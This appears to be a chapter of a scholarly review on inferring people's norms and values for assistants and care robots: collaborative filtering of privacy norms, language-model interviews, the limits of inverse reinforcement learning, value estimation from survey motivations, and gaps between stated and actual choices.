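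Serramia, Seymour and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Privacy Preferences for Smart Devices as Norms*, worked out the procedure and tested it. It starts with a table that has a row for each user and a column for each situation. Entries run from −1 (total disapproval) to 1 (total approval). Here 0 means that the user is neutral, and unknown preferences stay blank. In the paper's example, three users of voice assistants judge who may receive their data:

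| User | Manufacturer | Internet provider | Developers of add-on apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | ? |
| 2 | −1 | ? | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | ? | 1 |

To predict User 1's view of the app developers, the system first measures how far she is from each of the others. It takes the questions both have answered and adds up the differences:

*sep*(*u*, *u′*) = Σₓ |*p*ᵤ(*x*) − *p*ᵤ′(*x*)|

User 1 shares only the manufacturer question with the other two. Her distance is 0 from User 2 and 2 from User 3. The system selects everyone within a chosen maximum distance as neighbours, and if that yields too few people, it adds the next closest until it reaches a minimum number. With a maximum distance of 0.5 and a minimum of one neighbour, it selects only User 2. It predicts the average of the neighbours' answers, which here is −1.

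The last step turns the number into a norm. With thresholds of −0.25 and 0.25, the system prohibits an action if its number is below the first threshold, permits it if the number is above the second, and creates no norm if the number is in between. User 1 gets a norm that prohibits sharing data with app developers.

Serramia and colleagues also describe thresholds that depend on the system's confidence, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the neighbours are far from the user or disagree with each other. With confidence *k*, the system prohibits an action if the prediction is at most −1 + *k*/3 and permits it if the prediction is at least 1 − 2*k*/3. At full confidence these thresholds are −0.67 and 0.33, so a prediction of 0.5 creates a permission but a prediction of −0.5 creates no prohibition. For personal data, one would expect the opposite. They do suggest, separately, that the system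 could prohibit more readily in sensitive contexts.

Because the separation is a sum, two people who differ by 0.1 on each of 20 questions are as far apart as two who flatly contradict each other on the only question they share. This favours neighbours who answered few of the same questions as the user. Confidence has a similar problem. In the example it is 1, the maximum, although the prediction rests on one person and one shared answer. The original proposal suggested taking the number of shared answers into account, but the formula leaves this out. To guard against such cases, the researchers required at least five shared questions and five neighbours in their experiments.

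They ran these experiments on the survey data of Abdi and colleagues. They set aside 347 participants, hid a fifth of each one's answers, and predicted the hidden answers from those of similar people among the other 1,390 participants. Over 12,007 predictions, the average error was 0.60, apparently in points on the survey's five-point scale. Using the whole population's average answer gave an error of 1.04, and guessing at random gave 1.61.

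In a second test, 47 participants answered 32 questions each and then rated three predicted norms and three random ones without knowing which was which. They rated the predicted norms significantly higher, but the improvement closed only 24% of the gap between the random norms' ratings and a perfect score. Although people rarely give perfect scores even to norms they want, this is a much weaker result than the prediction errors would suggest.

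### Users who differ from their neighbours

One objection to collaborative filtering is that it gives unusual users the majority's norms. Serramia and colleagues reply that their method captures minority views. For example, most people dislike sharing video-call data with the assistant's provider, but "in many instances" the system correctly predicted that a user would approve. They don't report the number of instances or how often the system wrongly predicted approval.

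They also tested the method on participants expected to be hard to predict, and the average error rose only to 0.75. But they selected the 100 people whose own answers varied the most from one situation to another, which is different from disagreeing with other people. Someone who finds every flow of data perfectly acceptable has no variation and would count as easy to predict, however rare her view is.

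The method can serve a minority if its members resemble each other and enough of them are in the table. It has more trouble with someone who is unusual in one respect. Suppose Lena agrees with her neighbours about everything the robot has asked, but doesn't want her son to know when she leaves the building, because they have quarrelled. Nothing in her other answers reveals this, and her neighbours are all happy for their children to know, so the method predicts a clear yes for her.

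A natural remedy is to treat predictions as suggestions that the user can confirm or reject. Serramia and colleagues originally proposed asking the user when confidence is low or the context is sensitive, and using the prediction to shape the question. They expect people to answer truthfully if they face fewer and more relevant questions, but they did not test this. The proposal wouldn't help Lena. Her neighbours all agree, so the system would be too confident in its prediction to ask her. It would also infer which contexts are sensitive from the whole pool of users, for instance from how often they prohibit something, so it would miss a matter that is sensitive only for her.

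Confidence is still worth measuring. In the 2023 experiments, more confident predictions tended to have smaller errors, with a correlation of −0.67 between confidence and error size. Nearly all of this correlation came from how much the neighbours agreed with each other, and their distance from the user added almost nothing. A system could use confidence to decide where to ask, while also checking a few of its confident predictions at random. These checks would show how often it is wrong about people like Lena, though some of the questions would turn out to be unnecessary.

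The wording of the confirmation also matters. The proposal starts from the observation that people accept default settings they don't want, and a pre-selected answer is a kind of default. "Your son may see when you go out. OK?" encourages a tired user to just say yes. Showing both options without a recommendation would avoid this but would save less time.

Serramia and colleagues acknowledge that the method also needs many users. A nursing home with 40 residents would have to draw on answers from other homes. The researchers assume one user per device and leave families who share a speaker to future work. In a shared home, a wrong prediction can also affect other people. If the robot counts Lena's predicted yes as agreement, it may announce a consensus that doesn't exist.

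### Interviews by language models

The methods described so far all need a list of situations written in advance. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) proposed letting a language model write the questions. In this method, called generative active task elicitation, the model asks open-ended questions or invents borderline cases for the user to judge, then uses the conversation to make decisions on the user's behalf. It might ask Omar, who wants no music in the evening, "Would it bother you if the music were quiet enough to talk over?" The table has no column for volume, and Omar might not have thought to mention it.

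The paper's experiments compared such interviews with instructions that users write unaided and with active learning, in which the system picks existing examples for the user to label. The paper concluded that interviews could overcome many of the difficulties of both. It used models from 2023, which are far behind today's, so its results are at best a starting point for judging what an interview could achieve now.

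Open answers are also harder to turn into norms. "Fine, as long as it's soft and nobody is on the phone" gives permission on two conditions, and the robot has to decide what volume counts as "soft". A model may misread the answer or influence it with the examples it offers. The model could at least state the norm it has inferred and let Omar correct it before storing it in his profile.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which data a personal assistant could share in a range of scenarios. Their system gives a language model some of a user's earlier decisions as examples and combines its predictions with collaborative filtering. The language model can make predictions, without retraining, about the new types of data that an agent constantly encounters and that have no column in the collaborative filtering table. The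 system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, and 94.4% of those about which it was highly confident. Its accuracy was 66.9% without any of the user's earlier decisions, and decisions from one to four earlier requests improved this by 10.8%.

*PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested how well nine recent language models could predict people's answers about sharing data without seeing their earlier decisions. It used 1,000 participants from five privacy studies, including the one by Wu and colleagues. Each model received a description of the person's experience with AI and stated privacy attitudes, and in three of the studies also demographic facts such as age. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 40.4% of the answers right. Larger models and more reasoning made almost no difference, and people with a lot of AI experience were the hardest to predict.

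The two percentages are not directly comparable. Most questions in *PrivacySIM* had four or five possible answers, so random guessing would score only 20% or 25% on them. But the contrast fits what the survey of voice assistants found about attitudes. A few of a user's own decisions seem to be more informative than a general description of her, even when a very capable model reads the description.

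Flemings and Annavaram conclude that models need richer information about users. An interview is one way to get it, though they did not test one. Their results suggest that an interviewer with only a few minutes should ask Omar to decide some difficult cases rather than ask how much he cares about privacy.

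## Inferring value preferences from choices and the reasons given for them

A few of a person's decisions help predict her next ones, but we may learn little about her values from them. Someone who puts solar panels on her roof may care about sustainability, her electricity bill, both or neither. The difference matters when circumstances change. If panels stop paying for themselves, people who bought them to save money will lose interest, while those who bought them for the climate may not.

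The weighted sum of values shows why the purchase reveals so little. If panels score 1 on sustainability and 1 on savings, moving weight from one value to the other leaves their total unchanged, so the purchase is consistent with many value systems. A choice between cheap panels from a dirty factory and more expensive ones from a clean factory would reveal more, but only if the buyer chooses in line with her values, which her behaviour alone cannot establish.

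### Why behaviour cannot settle the matter alone

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's behaviour. This function assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how much the person wants it. Economists have done much the same since the 1980s under the name "dynamic discrete choice". Both fields usually assume that people act to maximise their total reward over time, apart from some random variation.

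Even under this assumption, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an observer can always set the reward for an action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This fits perfectly and explains nothing. More generally, anyone can replace a reward *r* with

*r*ₕ(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + *β* Σₛ′ *h*(*s′*) *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) − *h*(*s*)

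without changing what the person would do. Here *s* is the present situation, *a* the action, *p* the probability of each next situation *s′*, and *β* the discount on the future. The function *h* can attach any number to any situation. In effect, the person receives a bonus on entering a situation and pays it back on leaving, so the bonuses cancel out.

Reward functions that fit a person's past choices equally well can predict different choices in a new environment. Suppose Omar always sits by the window in the common room. He may like the light, or he may want to be far from the loudspeaker. If the staff move the loudspeaker to the window, the two explanations predict different seats, and his next choice will help distinguish them. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch that two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward function up to a constant.

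Another solution is to fix the reward of one option in advance. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people who read serial fiction, in which Lee, Sudhir and Wang assumed that giving up on a story has a reward of zero. This let them separate how much readers enjoyed an episode from how much they looked forward to the next one.

These remedies rely on the person being rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which covers all her reasoning, habits and biases and turns what she wants into behaviour *π*:

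*p*(*R*) = *π*

An observer sees only the behaviour, *π*. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. Their one-line proof uses a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward.

Suppose Ruth watches television every evening. She may love television and act sensibly to get it. She may want nothing in particular and act from habit. Or she may hate television and reliably do the opposite of what she wants. All three accounts predict the same behavior. Changing her surroundings won't show which is right either, because each account can include a planner, a rule for how her wants lead to actions, that specifies what she does in every setting.

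The third account is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help to rule it out. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. If a planner and a reward function explain Ruth's behaviour, so do the same reward function with its sign reversed and a planner that reverses it back. In any reasonable programming language, the two reversals add very little code.

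The simplest explanations of Ruth's choices are empty, such as a reward of 1 for whatever she does. A realistic account, with her forgetfulness and particular biases, would almost certainly be longer, though the paper argues for this rather than proving it. A preference for simplicity would then count against the account we would believe. Also, whatever a system does on Ruth's behalf, some reward function fits everything the system has observed and makes its loss at least half the largest possible.

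The observer therefore has to make assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, which they cannot get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and note that people must share many of them, since they often agree about who is being irrational. For example, Rawat and Rust report a 2025 study in which Anderson, Rosen, Rust and Wong assumed that professional tennis players want to win. This let the researchers infer what the players believed about their serves, and they attributed poor choices to distorted beliefs.

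The tennis method can't be used in a common room because nobody knows the residents' goals in advance. Rawat and Rust also find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who don't optimise.

Asking people for their reasons adds evidence, but a written reason is just more behaviour. It narrows down someone's values only if we also assume that people tend to mean what they write.

### An energy survey with reasons attached

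Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, make a version of that assumption, which they take from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. He holds that "valuing is deliberatively consequential", meaning that someone who values privacy is disposed to treat effects on privacy as reasons when she decides what to do. If she deliberates this way when choosing, her values should show in her motivation, which is the reason she gives in her own words. Their methods therefore give priority to motivations when choices and motivations point to different values.

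The data come from the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, which consulted residents on its energy policy in April and May 2020. Each of the 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six policies and could then write a motivation for each policy they had given points to. In total, 876 participants wrote 3,229 motivations. Four annotators marked the values they found in these texts and agreed on a list of 18. Liscio and colleagues kept five common ones: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership (somebody taking charge), cooperation, and self-determination.

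A value-option matrix connects these values to the policy options. Each person's matrix has a row for each value and a column for each option, with a 1 where the value is relevant to that option for that person and a 0 otherwise. Everyone starts with the same matrix, which has a 1 wherever at least 20 motivations in the whole survey mentioned the value in support of the option. The methods then adapt the matrix to each person.

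The table shows this starting matrix with the points from the paper's own example.

| | 1. Municipality takes the lead | 2. Residents do it themselves | 3. Market decides | 4. Large-scale generation in a few places | 5. Energy storage | 6. Major national supplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Points given** | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 20 | |
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
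| Nature and landscape | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 70 |
| Leadership | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80 |
| Self-determination | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 |

### Five ways to estimate a ranking

Method C uses only the choices. It multiplies the matrix *VO* by the list of points *C*, which gives each value the points of all the policies it supports:

*U* = *VO* × *C*ᵀ

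Cooperation, for example, gets 10 + 20 + 30 + 20 = 80. The participant's estimated ranking is cost-effectiveness, cooperation, nature, leadership, self-determination.

With this starting matrix, method C distinguishes poorly between people's value preferences. Cost-effectiveness is relevant to every policy, so it receives all the points and ranks first, or joint first, for everyone. The first two policies are relevant to all five values, so points given to them raise every value's score equally and don't affect the ranking. On average, people gave those two policies more than half their points.

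Method M ranks a person's values by how often the person mentions each one in their motivations. It ignores the points, so two passing mentions of cost in support of policies with 5 points each outrank one mention of self-determination in support of a policy with 90. It also provides no information about the 500 people who wrote no motivation.

Method TB ("tie breaker") starts from an existing ranking and uses motivations only to separate tied values. With points of 30, 40, 10, 20, 0 and 0, leadership and cooperation both score 80. If the person mentions cooperation but not leadership in their motivations, cooperation ranks higher.

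Method MC treats motivations as more relevant than choices and changes the matrix itself. Suppose the participant in the table writes a motivation only for the market policy, and it mentions only cooperation. This conflicts with her ranking from method C, which puts cost-effectiveness above cooperation. MC therefore treats cost-effectiveness as irrelevant to her choice of this policy and changes its matrix entry from 1 to 0. Cost-effectiveness loses the policy's 30 points and falls to 70, so cooperation now comes first with 80. Cost-effectiveness and nature are tied at 70, and method TB can't break the tie because she mentioned neither.

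Method MO compares the motivations a person gives for different policies. Suppose she cites leadership in support of the municipality taking the lead, and self-determination in support of residents running their own projects. The starting matrix marks both values as relevant to both policies, so her two motivations appear to rank the values in opposite orders. To resolve this, the method stops counting self-determination as relevant to the municipality's lead and leadership as relevant to the residents' projects.

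| Evidence used | Cost | Nature | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: points alone | 100 | 70 | 60 | 80 | 30 |
| MC: mentions cooperation for policy 3 | 70 | 70 | 60 | 80 | 30 |
| MC: mentions self-determination for policy 4 | 80 | 50 | 60 | 80 | 30 |
| MO: mentions leadership for policy 1, self-determination for policy 2 | 100 | 70 | 40 | 80 | 20 |

The third row shows a weakness of method MC. If her only motivation is that large-scale generation would serve self-determination, the method takes that policy's 20 points away from cost-effectiveness and nature. But it never changes a 0 to a 1, so self-determination gains nothing and stays last, even though it is the only value she mentioned. The motivation also moves nature below leadership, although she mentioned neither.

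Liscio and colleagues also ran three of the methods in sequence (MO, then MC, then TB), which reduced the average number of ones in the matrix from 21 to about 16. They warn that these losses could be harmful if a system started with a sparser matrix or used the methods over several rounds of consultation.

### How the estimates compared with human judgement

Two evaluators who already knew the survey read a sample of participants' choices and motivations without seeing the estimated rankings. For each participant, they compared up to four pairs of values, drawn from those on which the methods disagreed. The evaluators judged which value the participant preferred or whether the participant valued both equally, or said they couldn't tell.

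On pairs where the two evaluators agreed, the combined method matched them 2.64 times as often as method C did. Methods M and MC also did better than C, while MO did slightly worse. Method M did nearly as well as the combined method, so the points added little once the motivations were known.

The evidence is weaker than the ratio suggests. The evaluators made 1,047 comparisons and could not tell in 281 of them. Both gave an answer for the same pair 269 times, but they agreed only 122 times (45%). Their kappa score, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.247. So two informed readers of the same texts disagreed about someone's values more often than not, and the main result is based on the pairs where they agreed.

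Method C was also a weak baseline, since it ranked cost-effectiveness first for every participant. A matrix that distinguished better between the policies might have drawn more information from the points. The evaluators judged participants' value preferences partly by reading their motivations, so it is no surprise that methods based on motivations came closest to the evaluators' answers. The survey was over by the time of the evaluation, and nobody asked the participants whether the rankings were right.

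Averaged over all participants, the two sources differ most on leadership. It came first in the rankings from motivations but tied for last with self-determination in those from choices. The annotators found 458 mentions of leadership, 349 of them in support of the municipality taking the lead. This was the most popular policy, but in method C, points given to it can't raise leadership above any other value. Much of the apparent conflict between what people chose and what they wrote may therefore come from the matrix.

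### Choosing whom to question

When a person's choices and motivations conflict, the system may have misread her text, or she may really be inconsistent. Liscio and colleagues propose that an AI agent ask her about the conflict. She could then correct a misreading, or reconsider and change her points or add a motivation. Few people will put up with many such questions, so their disambiguation strategy starts with the people whose choices and motivations produce the most different value rankings.

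They measure this with the Kemeny distance, named after the mathematician John Kemeny. For a ranking from choices *C* and a ranking from motivations *M*, it is

*d*(*C*, *M*) = ½ Σⱼ Σₖ |*x*ᶜⱼₖ − *x*ᴹⱼₖ|

where *x*ⱼₖ is 1 if the ranking puts value *j* above value *k*, −1 if it puts *k* above *j*, and 0 if they are tied. In practice, each pair in opposite order adds 2 to the distance, and each pair tied in only one ranking adds 1. Five values make ten pairs, so the largest possible distance is 20.

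The participant who wrote only about cooperation has a distance of 8. Her choices rank cost-effectiveness above cooperation and her motivation ranks it below, which adds 2. The other 6 come from the four values she didn't mention, which method M leaves tied and method C puts in order. Someone whose motivations mentioned none of the five values would have a distance of 10 without contradicting their choices, while two complete rankings with three pairs in opposite order are only 6 apart. The strategy therefore tends to pick people who wrote little over people who contradicted themselves, and in the experiment it chose participants with fewer motivations than average.

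Liscio and colleagues simulated the questioning with existing annotations. They trained a Dutch language model from 2020, with 125 million parameters, to recognise the five values in a text, starting with the labelled motivations of 10% of the participants available for training. In each of several rounds, they added the labels for 39 more people, as if those people had answered the agent's questions. They compared their strategy with picking people at random and with picking the texts about which the model was least certain.

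The strategy did not clearly beat either baseline. All three approached the accuracy of a model trained on all the data after using about 30% of the motivations, and the estimated value rankings improved at a similar pace. Liscio and colleagues suggest that the dataset was too small to show a difference, and that distance may be a poor guide to who is worth asking. The average distance was 8.0, the same as for the participant who wrote only about cooperation, so a distance that large was typical.

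Today's much larger language models would probably make fewer labelling mistakes, so any questioning strategy would have fewer to correct. Genuine contradictions would remain, and the experiment did not test whether asking people about them helps. A better strategy might count only pairs ranked in opposite order and ignore ties. The one contradiction in the example would then lead to an easy question: "Does cooperation matter more to you here than cost?"

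### Whether motivations show what moved someone

In his 2001 article "The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail", the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions and that people find reasons for them afterwards. If he is right, the reason a person gives for a choice may show which values sound respectable rather than which ones moved the person. For example, Omar may say that evening music disturbs his rest when he actually objects because he can't stand Ruth's taste.

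The survey's design encouraged this kind of justification, because people wrote only after dividing their points, and only in support of policies they had favoured. A resident who gave a policy no points because it would spoil the view had nowhere to say so. The human evaluation can't measure how often motivations were made up, because a reader who finds a motivation convincing will rank the values accordingly, whether or not it is sincere.

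Liscio and colleagues set Haidt's account aside in a footnote, saying that they aim to support and legitimise public participation, not to model how individuals make moral decisions. This is a fair answer for a municipality, because the council can discuss a citizen's written motivation with her even if she thought of it after choosing. Haidt's objection also seems less damaging when people divide 100 points among six energy policies than when they react instantly to a robot. But with this defence, Liscio and colleagues give up part of the original claim, which was that motivations reveal the value preferences behind a choice.

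To predict Omar's view of a new norm, a robot needs that original claim to hold. It could check the claim by hiding one of his choices, estimating his values from the motivations he gave for the others, and testing whether those values predict the hidden choice better than his other choices do. For example, if he really cares about rest, he should also object to a loud quiz show at the same hour. Liscio and colleagues did not run such a test, although the survey data would allow it.

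### Learning value systems from demonstrations

Some researchers build values into the model of behaviour instead of using written motivations. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can predict a great deal without identifying any values. Rawat and Rust describe a 2024 project at Google Maps that learned route preferences from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16–24%. But a driver, or anyone who disagrees with her, can't tell which values a reward function with 360 million parameters represents.

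Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give each value its own reward function and combine them with weights:

*r*(*s*, *a*) = Σᵥ *w*(*v*) × *r*ᵥ(*s*, *a*)

Here *r*ᵥ, the "grounding" of value *v*, measures how far an action serves that value, and the weights *w* are the agent's value preferences. The formula is the same weighted sum used to score norms, applied to each action in turn, but no policy maker supplies the scores. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues start with only a list of value names and try to learn both the groundings and the weights. Their algorithms learn from demonstrations (recorded sequences of actions) and from people's judgments of which of two sequences is better.

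Learning the groundings and the weights together brings back the identification problem in another form. If the system doubles its measure of quiet and halves the weight on quiet, the total and the predicted behaviour stay the same. The system needs a common scale for the groundings before it can compare how much residents care about quiet.

The paper tests the approach in two simulations. In the first, which involves firefighters, the main difficulty is learning what the values mean. In the second, drivers choose routes on a road network modelled on Shanghai's, and the weights are hard to learn because some values rise and fall together. If the fastest route also uses the least fuel, a driver who takes it may care about either speed or economy, like the buyer of solar panels. Only trips where the fastest route isn't the most economical can separate the two, and a driver may rarely face one.

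The method assumes that agents act mainly on their values, which is the kind of normative assumption Armstrong and Mindermann call for. Both tests use simulated agents, so the researchers can make the assumption true. In a nursing home it will often be false, because residents also act out of habit, fatigue or politeness. A resident who leaves the room when the music starts may want to rest or may be going to fetch her glasses, and asking her would be quicker than waiting for enough demonstrations to tell.

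## How stated preferences differ from what people choose

Asking a resident why she left the common room is quick, but her answer may be a poor guide to what she does next time. In economics, a person's stated preference is what she says she wants or would choose, and her revealed preference is what her actual choices suggest she wants. The two are harder to compare for norms, because preferences over norms are judgements about what is appropriate. Ruth may think it wrong to play music during someone's phone call, predict that she never would, and then do it. Her prediction was mistaken, but she may still sincerely think it wrong. Similarly, drivers who break a speed limit can still want the town to have one.

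### Real and imagined harm

FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, gave 20 people £20 each and let them spend it to spare another volunteer painful electric shocks. In each of 20 rounds, paying £1 cancelled the shock and paying less weakened it. At the end, a random multiplier could turn the money they kept into as much as £200. Participants met the other volunteer, who was working with the researchers, and felt a mild shock themselves. They then watched what they believed was live video of the shocks. Another 26 people read a short description of the situation and said what they would do.

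On average, the readers said they would keep £1.53, and only 7% said they would keep any of the money. The people with real money kept £12.52 on average, and all of them kept some. The difference is about two standard deviations (Cohen's *d* = 2.05), which is very large for a psychology experiment. Of 88 people asked to predict the result, 74% wrongly expected participants to do less harm when the stakes were real.

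However, the two groups faced slightly different questions. The readers considered whether to give up their £20 to stop the shocks, while the others made twenty small decisions, each allowing a compromise. In a second study, FeldmanHall and colleagues tried three fuller hypothetical versions. The first was a longer text, and the second took people through the 20 rounds on a computer. The third kept everything from the real version, including the meeting and the sample shock, except the money and the other person's shocks. People kept more with each version, and the amount they kept in the third did not differ significantly from the amount in the real one.

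Only 15 people took part in that last version, so it could have missed a modest difference. Still, its money and shocks were imaginary, which suggests that the lack of detail in the original description caused much of the gap. The question "Would you turn the music down for a neighbour?" also lacks detail. A robot would probably get a more accurate answer if it named the neighbour and said how much of the song was left.

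Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, found a gap between what people said they would do and what people did, in a choice where nobody stood to gain money. They showed 192 students two cages connected to a shock machine. In 20 seconds, five mice in one cage would receive a very painful shock, unless the student pressed a button that sent it to a single mouse in the other. (The machine never delivered a shock.) The button was pressed by 84% of these students, but only 66% of the 83 students who read about the situation said they would press it. A system therefore can't simply assume that people are more selfish than they claim.

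The "real" choice was also partly hypothetical. Participants said in the debriefing that they had been 55% sure, on average, that no shock would follow. Bostyn and colleagues reply that most participants had felt very uncomfortable, and that accounting for their doubts did not change the results.

All the students had also judged ten hypothetical dilemmas about harming one to save several. Those who approved more of the sacrifice were more likely to say they would press the button, with an odds ratio of 2.14. The odds ratio for actually pressing it was 1.35, which could easily be due to chance. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little value for predicting behaviour.

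That conclusion was too strong. The psychologists Evans and Brandt tested the difference between the two ratios and found that it was not significant. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, accepted the point. They noted that the study had less than a 50% chance of detecting even a medium-sized difference, and asked other laboratories for preregistered replications.

Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Hypotheticals*, later used people instead of mice. Psyche's *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality* reports that hundreds of participants first answered hypothetical dilemmas and came to the laboratory two weeks later. There they had to either let two people receive painful shocks or shock a third person instead. According to the summary in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, the earlier answers moderately predicted what participants did.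 Hypothetical answers therefore seem informative, but not enough to replace observing what people do.

### Privacy, money and social media

The best-known gap concerns privacy. In *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (2017), Athey, Catalini and Tucker studied 3,108 undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had signed up to receive $100 in bitcoin. The researchers asked students for their friends' email addresses and offered some students a pizza to share. The pizza made students less likely to protect their friends by giving false addresses, even those who had said they cared about privacy. The order in which a web page listed digital wallets also affected which one students picked, although some wallets protected privacy better than others.

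Daniel Solove, a privacy lawyer, replied to this line of research in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021). He argues that the behaviour in such studies involves a decision about risk in one context, whereas the attitudes concern the value of privacy in general. A student who gives away an address for a pizza has judged that little harm will come of it. She has not put a price on privacy, and she could still vote for a strict privacy law without contradicting herself. Solove adds that people cannot manage their privacy one decision at a time, because there are too many decisions and the risks are too hard to assess.

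Solove's distinction fits the voice-assistant survey by Abdi and colleagues, where general privacy concern only weakly predicted even other survey answers. Some of the "paradox" would therefore appear even in a study that measured no behavior. But his reply doesn't explain why the order of a list should matter. A student whose concern for privacy is fixed should pick the same wallet wherever it appears in the list. The pizza result is also odd evidence of how students value their own privacy, since the addresses belonged to their friends. In a shared home, one resident's permission can expose the others in the same way.

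Economists have enough studies to estimate "hypothetical bias", the difference between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. List and Gallet (2001), in a meta-analysis of 29 experiments, found that people overstated their valuations by a factor of about three on average. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, used only studies that elicited hypothetical and actual payments in the same way. Across 83 comparisons from 28 studies, the median ratio of hypothetical to actual payment was 1.35, but a few very high ratios pulled up the average.

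A resident who says she would pay £13.50 a month for a quieter robot would actually pay £10, going by the median. Correcting answers this way may work tolerably for a group but not for an individual, because some people's answers are accurate and others are several times too high. The correction also doesn't cover norms that take up people's time or embarrass them.

Social media platforms observe an enormous number of choices but rarely ask users what they want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's ranking of posts by predicted engagement with a chronological feed. In February 2023, about 800 users rated posts from both of their own feeds. Of the political posts that the algorithm selected, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, but users did not prefer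 the political posts it selected.

Across all posts, political or not, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, so engagement is some evidence of what they want. Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed ranked by what users said they wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility towards political opponents, but may have shown people more posts from their own side. Asking users about single posts does not show whether they want a feed that favours their side.

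### Why answers and choices come apart

Several causes can produce the same gap, and they call for different responses. The examples in this table are invented.

| Cause | Example in the home | Which evidence misleads | A possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer costs nothing | Omar says he would wait ten minutes so that others get help first | His answer | Ask when there is a real queue |
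| Wanting to look good | Lena tells a nurse that she doesn't mind the music | Her answer | Let her answer in private |
| Impulse | Ruth keeps watching a quarrelsome talk show she would rather avoid | Her choice | Ask the next day whether she is glad she watched |
| A default | Lena leaves the robot's camera on because it came that way | Her choice | Start with it off for a week |
| Missing information | Omar allows recordings because he thinks the robot deletes them at night | Possibly both | Explain, then ask again |
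| A different question | Ruth approves of "music in the evening" but turns off a loud march | Neither | Ask about the march |

The last cause involves no real contradiction, because Ruth's two reactions concern different contexts. Solove makes a similar point about the privacy experiments.

The experiments only partly separate the other causes. FeldmanHall and colleagues asked people who had made the choice with real money whether they had felt watched, and found no significant link between their answers and how much they kept. But only 15 people answered, and the wish to look good would more plausibly affect the readers, whom this test did not cover. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that inexperience with such situations and a desire to signal virtue may explain their own result, but they call both explanations speculation.

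*The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, another comparison of real and hypothetical dilemmas, suggests that emotion helps explain the difference. People in a real situation may be in a "hot" emotional state, while people who imagine it are in a "cold" one and mispredict how much the hot state would affect them. This explanation is compatible with the results of FeldmanHall and colleagues, whose fuller scenarios may have put people closer to the hot state. It also means that a calm answer can be sincere but still wrong about what the person would choose. That isn't always a defect when the answer is used to set a norm, because residents might reasonably prefer to decide while calm what the robot should do when they quarrel.

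### Estimating one set of preferences from both sources

Economists don't have to discard either source. In 1990, the transport researchers Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa proposed estimating a single set of preferences from actual choices and survey answers together. Their method has an equation for each source:

*U*ᴿ = *βx* + *αw* + *ε*

*U*ˢ = *βx* + *γz* + *ν*

*U*ᴿ is the utility (roughly, the attractiveness) of an option when someone really chooses, and *U*ˢ is its utility when she answers a survey. Both depend on the same features *x* of the option, with the same coefficients *β*. The terms *αw* and *γz* cover influences on only one source, such as habit for real choices or the order of the questions for survey answers. The errors *ε* and *ν* cover everything the analyst has not measured. They can differ in size, and a scale factor *μ* links their variances:

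Var(*ε*) = *μ*² × Var(*ν*)

If survey answers are noisier than real choices, *μ* is below 1. Multiplying the survey equation by *μ* gives its errors the same variance as those in the equation for real choices. A program can then search for the values of *β*, *α*, *γ* and *μ* that make all the recorded choices and answers most probable.

Suppose residents choose between schedules for a robot that can work more quietly if it moves more slowly. For real choices, an extra hour of quiet adds 1.2 to a schedule's utility and each extra minute of waiting for help subtracts 0.06. With the logistic formula from the Bradley–Terry model, and no influences specific to one source, a scale factor of 0.5 has this effect:

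| Schedule compared with the present one | Difference in utility | Residents who really choose it | Residents who say they would (*μ* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more hour of quiet, 10 more minutes of waiting | 0.6 | 65% | 57% |
| Two more hours of quiet, no extra waiting | 2.4 | 92% | 77% |

The coefficients estimated from the survey alone are 0.6 for quiet and −0.03 for waiting, half their size in real choices. Both sources imply that an hour of quiet is worth 20 minutes of waiting. The survey coefficients are smaller because the answers are noisier, not because residents care less about quiet and waiting when asked.

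Combining surveys with real choices is also more informative than using only the better of the two. If the robot's quiet mode has always been slow, real choices can't show what residents think of quiet without a delay. A survey can vary noise and waiting time separately, while real choices show how strongly people respond when their decisions have consequences.

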